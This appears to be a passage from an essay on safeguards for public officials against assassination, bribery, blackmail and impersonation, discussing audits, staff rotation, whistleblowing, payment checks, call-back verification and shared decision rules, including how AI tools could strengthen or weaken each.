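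The police cannot give every official a bodyguard. Guarding one person around the clock takes at least five officers, allowing for shifts and holidays. England and Wales have roughly 18,000 councillors, so guarding them all would take about 90,000 officers, well over half of the police. Sir Robert Buckland, who is reviewing the 2021 murder of the MP Sir David Amess, says that providing bodyguards even for MPs alone would be impractical and "would change the nature of our democracy", because constituents expect to be able to meet their representative (Professional Security Magazine's *Security of members of Parliament*).

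The cheaper alternative is to give local officials somebody to call. Since 2024, British councillors and mayors have had access to a police adviser in their local force, as MPs already did. In 2025 the US Capitol Police increased their agreements with local forces from about 115 to more than 350, but the United States has around 18,000 law enforcement agencies. After the murder of the former minister Ann Widdecombe at her home in July 2026, the British government ordered a review of protection for people in public life, including local representatives, to report within six months. The Home Office's *Root-and-branch review of security for those in public life* (2026) cites a finding that 55% of candidates in May's local elections experienced harassment or intimidation.

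The danger to local officials is hard to estimate. Only two of the 74 incidents in the Secret Service study involved a state or city official, but the study selected prominent targets. The most common known motive in Meloy and Amman's cases was dissatisfaction with a court or other government process, and local officials make many of those decisions. AI also changes the risk most for local officials, because a criminal who would not spend a week researching a planning officer may let an AI agent do it.

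### Audits

Auditors can help protect against bribery, which bodyguards can't stop, by raising the chance of discovery. The price of a bribe depends heavily on that chance.

Benjamin Olken tested whether audits reduce corruption in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Normally, the government audited about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, officials in randomly chosen villages were told that their project was certain to be audited. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost. Olken measured missing spending as the difference between this estimate and what the villages reported spending.

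In villages with the usual risk of an audit, about 28% of the spending was missing, compared with 19% where an audit was certain. Inviting more villagers to meetings about the project had little effect on average. Olken estimated that the audits saved more than they cost. Most of the theft continued even where an audit was certain, probably because auditors found plenty of faulty paperwork but less evidence that would convict anybody. Officials in those villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which an audit of the accounts wouldn't catch.

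Brazil has used audits on a much larger scale. From 2003 the federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and sent auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. By 2015 the auditors had visited nearly 2,000 of the country's roughly 5,570 municipalities. Because the selection was random, Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan could compare municipalities facing their second audit with those facing their first. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018) reports that an earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action against those involved 20% more likely. In their model, most of the reduction comes from officials' fear of the courts and of other consequences outside elections.

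Olken measured how officials behave when they know an audit is coming, whereas the Brazilian study measured the effect that remained years after one. Olken's much larger effect, about 30% of the missing money, is therefore not directly comparable.

Audits deter bribery indirectly, by making bribes more expensive and making it harder to complete the last step of an operation, staying undiscovered. AI can read every contract instead of a sample, which would let auditors cover far more for the same money. But it can also write convincing invoices and justifications, which weakens audits that rely on paperwork. Physical inspection will keep its value because AI can't change how much gravel is in a road. However, it doesn't help with bribes for planning decisions or court rulings, which leave nothing physical to inspect.

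### Rotating staff

No court will enforce a bribe, so the briber and the official have to trust each other. If officials move between posts regularly, neither side has time to build that trust.

In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-corruption Policy* (2004), Klaus Abbink tested in the laboratory whether rotating officials reduces bribery. Participants played either a firm, which could send money to an official, or the official, who could keep it and then choose whether to favour the firm at other participants' expense. Some pairs stayed together for the whole game, while in the rotation condition the computer matched firms with new officials every round. Rotation cut bribes by almost half and the resulting harmful decisions by about two-thirds. The sums were small, and the experiment did not test what happens when an official's replacement knows the same fixer.

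Rotating officials between posts interrupts the payment step of bribery and, even more, the lasting influence that makes a bribed official valuable. An AI agent could weaken this safeguard a little by keeping a file on every likely successor and approaching each one on their first day, but the successor would still have no reason to trust it. The loss of expertise is a more serious drawback, because a tax inspector who moves every two years never gets to know a complicated industry.

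Rotation also gives power to whoever decides the transfers. Robert Wade (1982) found that irrigation engineers in southern India paid politicians and superiors for profitable posts, then recovered the money from farmers. Frequent transfers gave those politicians and superiors more chances to sell posts.

### Whistleblowing under intimidation

Colleagues often know about corruption long before auditors do, but a corrupt official can threaten them. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel conclude in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019) that when whistleblowers fear retaliation, an authority should not investigate every report and should sometimes investigate without one.

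To see why, imagine a clerk who knows that her boss takes bribes. The boss can't see whether she has reported him, only whether investigators turn up, so he threatens to harm her if they do. Let R be that harm, p₁ the chance of an investigation if she reports, and p₀ the chance if she doesn't. Reporting increases the harm she can expect by

(p₁ − p₀) × R

If the authority investigates every report and nothing else, p₁ is 1 and p₀ is 0. An investigation then proves that she reported, so all of R depends on whether she reports. If p₁ is 0.7 and p₀ is 0.2, her report adds only half of R.

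The boss's position changes too. Under the first policy, the clerk keeps quiet, so nobody investigates and he never has to carry out his threat. Under the second, investigators turn up a fifth of the time even when she has said nothing. He must then either punish a loyal clerk, which is a burden to him and gives her less reason to stay loyal, or let it pass and lose credibility.

The drawback is that the authority ignores 30% of reports and spends money on investigations that no report prompted. The model also implies that a lack of complaints doesn't prove honesty, since staff may complain least about the bosses they fear most.

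A later field experiment supports the reasoning. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Laura Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by telephone. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so managers could not tell whether a worker had actually made a recorded complaint. Corrected for the added complaints, reports of sexual harassment rose from 1.8% to nearly 7%. The study concerned harassment rather than bribery, but the fear of retaliation is similar.

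Whistleblowing makes the last step, staying undiscovered, harder. Someone could use AI to weaken this safeguard by comparing an anonymous letter with employees' emails to guess who wrote it. A form with fixed answers, like the Bangladeshi survey, doesn't reveal a person's writing style. AI could also produce false complaints in bulk, which is another reason not to treat every report as proof.

### Following the money

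Banks have to verify their customers' identities, report suspicious payments and look more closely at accounts belonging to senior officials and their families. These checks interrupt the payment step, and they matter particularly for an AI agent, which cannot pass an identity check because it isn't a legal person. The account has to belong to a person or company, who can be found.

The weak point is a company whose real owner is unknown. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman had researchers pose as consultants and ask more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries to set up a company for them. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for none. Many countries have since tightened their rules, but the United States partly reversed this in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted American companies from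 a new duty to report their owners.

The main international standard for cryptocurrency is the travel rule of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, under which exchanges and similar firms must pass on the names of the sender and recipient with a transfer. The task force recommends this for transfers above $1,000. The US threshold is $3,000, and the EU has required it for transfers of any size between firms since the end of 2024. The GENIUS Act, a US law enacted in July 2025 that takes effect by January 2027, applies similar duties to companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. Issuers must also be technically able to freeze tokens if a court or agency lawfully orders it.

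All these rules apply to firms, but a person or a program can hold cryptocurrency without using a firm, so the checks apply mainly when somebody converts it into ordinary money. Investigators can trace payments on the public ledger, but they can't always stop them. After North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, its chief executive said within two weeks that most of it was still traceable but only about 3% had been frozen.

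Few laws deal specifically with payments by AI agents. The ordinary rules apply to whoever owns the account, and payment companies have written their own technical standards. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, has the user sign a digital mandate stating what the agent may buy and on what terms. Such a mandate would make it easier to find the human behind a payment. It would not reveal that a "consultancy fee" within the agreed limit was a bribe, but a manager who had signed for the fee would find it harder to claim that the agent had acted alone.

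Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that payment checks recover less than 0.1% of criminal money and cost businesses more than a hundred times that amount. His figures leave out the crimes that people don't attempt because they can't move the proceeds, and nobody can count those. When officials are bribed, even a check that recovers nothing may leave a record that prosecutors can use to convict someone years later.

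### Checking a message by another route

In September 2024 the US senator Ben Cardin joined a video call with a man who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had recently left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. The man began asking oddly political questions and pressed Cardin for his views on firing missiles into Russia. Cardin ended the call, and the State Department confirmed with Kuleba's side that the caller was not him.

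Checking through a second channel exposed the impostor for certain. An official who gets a sensitive request can call back on a number he already has, or ask an aide to contact the other office. This protects the information step, when an impersonator is after secrets or passwords, and also stops false orders. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video conference in which all the senior colleagues he saw were fake.

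The older check, recognising a face or voice, is now largely unreliable because AI can imitate both. Calling the person back on a known number is affected much less, because it depends on who controls that phone. An attacker who has also broken into the phone can defeat this check, so the most important requests need a meeting in person or an agreed code word.

Checking someone's identity takes a few minutes and causes some embarrassment, which may be the greater obstacle. A junior official is reluctant to tell a minister that he needs to check it is really her. A fixed rule helps because nobody then has to show distrust. The rule should also apply in a crisis, since impersonators often claim that there is no time to check.

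### Somewhere to report blackmail

A blackmailed official gives in when exposure looks worse than compliance, so an employer can help by making the secret less damaging. For most of the Cold War, governments dismissed gay officials partly because they feared blackmail, but the threat of dismissal was much of what made those officials vulnerable to it. After Britain opened its diplomatic service to gay people in 1991, gay diplomats had much less to lose by telling their employer.

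Under American security clearance rules, conduct that exposes someone to pressure counts against them, but steps they have taken to remove the pressure count in their favour. An official who reports an affair or a debt may therefore keep their job. Officials have to believe this for the rule to encourage reporting, since anyone who expects to be dismissed will keep quiet.

Once John Vassall had stolen documents for the KGB, he had a worse secret to hide than the photographs it had used to blackmail him. A scheme that protects officials only if they report blackmail before complying gives no help to those who have already done one small favour, but forgiving everything invites abuse. A sensible compromise is to make the penalty lighter the sooner an official comes forward.

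Confidential reporting interrupts the effort to keep an official compliant, and a modest improvement could make long silence much less likely. If a trusted office raised an official's monthly chance of telling someone from the 3% assumed earlier to 10%, the chance of the official staying silent for two years would fall from 48% to 8% (0.9²⁴).

The main risk is that blackmailers could use the office's files to find targets. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people, including details of debts, drug use and relationships. AI makes such a theft easier to commit and exploit, so an office of this kind should keep as few records as it can, on paper if necessary.

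### Decisions that need several people

If one official's approval is enough, a principal needs to compromise only one official. Requiring more approvals makes it harder to win approval through bribery or threats, but can make it easier to block approval by the same means. Suppose each official independently has a 10% chance of giving in to a bribe or threat, and would otherwise decide against the principal.

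| Rule | Chance of obtaining an approval | Chance of blocking one |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 10% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring unanimity suits decisions where the main danger is acting wrongly, such as suspending an election or handing over control of weapons. It is a poor rule for criminal prosecutions, because a single compromised official could block every case against the principal. Majority rule protects against both wrongful action and obstruction, though less strongly, and secret voting can prevent someone from buying a majority for almost nothing.

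Sharing a decision among several officials also reduces what an assassin can achieve by killing one of them. If any three of five officials can exercise a power, one death changes little. Sharing decisions is one of the few measures that work against assassination, blackmail and bribery alike.

The calculation assumes that the two officials decide independently, and laboratory evidence gives some reason to doubt this. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes Principle to the Lab* (2011), Jan Schickora compared officials who decided alone in a bribery game with pairs who decided jointly, and found that the pairs were more corrupt. In their discussions, the argument for taking the money usually prevailed over the argument about the harm to others. Two officials who share an office and a bribe act more like one decision-maker than two, so the second signature should come from someone in another department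 who decides without consulting the first official.

Officials' judgments can also become less independent if they rely on the same AI system. Suppose all three officials read the same AI-written summary of the file, and there is a 5% chance someone has tampered with the system. The chance of a bad approval under the unanimity rule is then at least 5%, about fifty times the figure in the table. Officials could use different systems, or at least one of them could read the original documents. That takes longer, and delay is already the main drawback of shared decisions. A flood or an attack may leave no time to find three people, so emergency powers usually go to one person. Those powers should expire quickly unless others renew them.

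### When the government is the principal

The checks described so far depend on the people who run them wanting them to work. In Peru, the people who might have investigated Montesinos's bribes worked for him. A president or minister who wants to use violence, threats or money could likewise disable the checks first, often by legal means.

A government can withdraw the protections it provides. In January 2025, President Trump withdrew the Secret Service detail of John Bolton, his critic and former adviser, despite an alleged Iranian plot to kill Bolton. Days later, he dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and corruption inside federal departments. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

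Rules that leave less to discretion are harder to abuse. Brazil's federal government employed the auditors who inspected municipalities, but it chose the municipalities by public lottery, which made it difficult to send auditors only to opponents. A government can still abolish the lottery or cut its budget, but people notice. Fixed terms, appointments that need another party's consent, and records kept by more than one institution work the same way. They don't stop a determined government, but they force it to do more in public and to involve more people, each of whom may refuse.

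Automation could remove that obstacle. With one change, a president could keep a single AI auditor from detecting misconduct, just as one insider could rig a system that scores every bid for a contract. A parliament or court that relied on its own system, run by its own staff, would at least have a chance of noticing.

Guatemala tried putting the check outside the government's control. From 2007, a UN-backed commission known by its Spanish initials, CICIG, worked with local prosecutors on corruption cases. In 2015 it helped expose a customs fraud that led to the resignation and arrest of the president, Otto Pérez Molina. Jimmy Morales won that year's presidential election on a promise of honesty. After the commission began investigating him and members of his family, he refused to renew its mandate, and it closed in September 2019.
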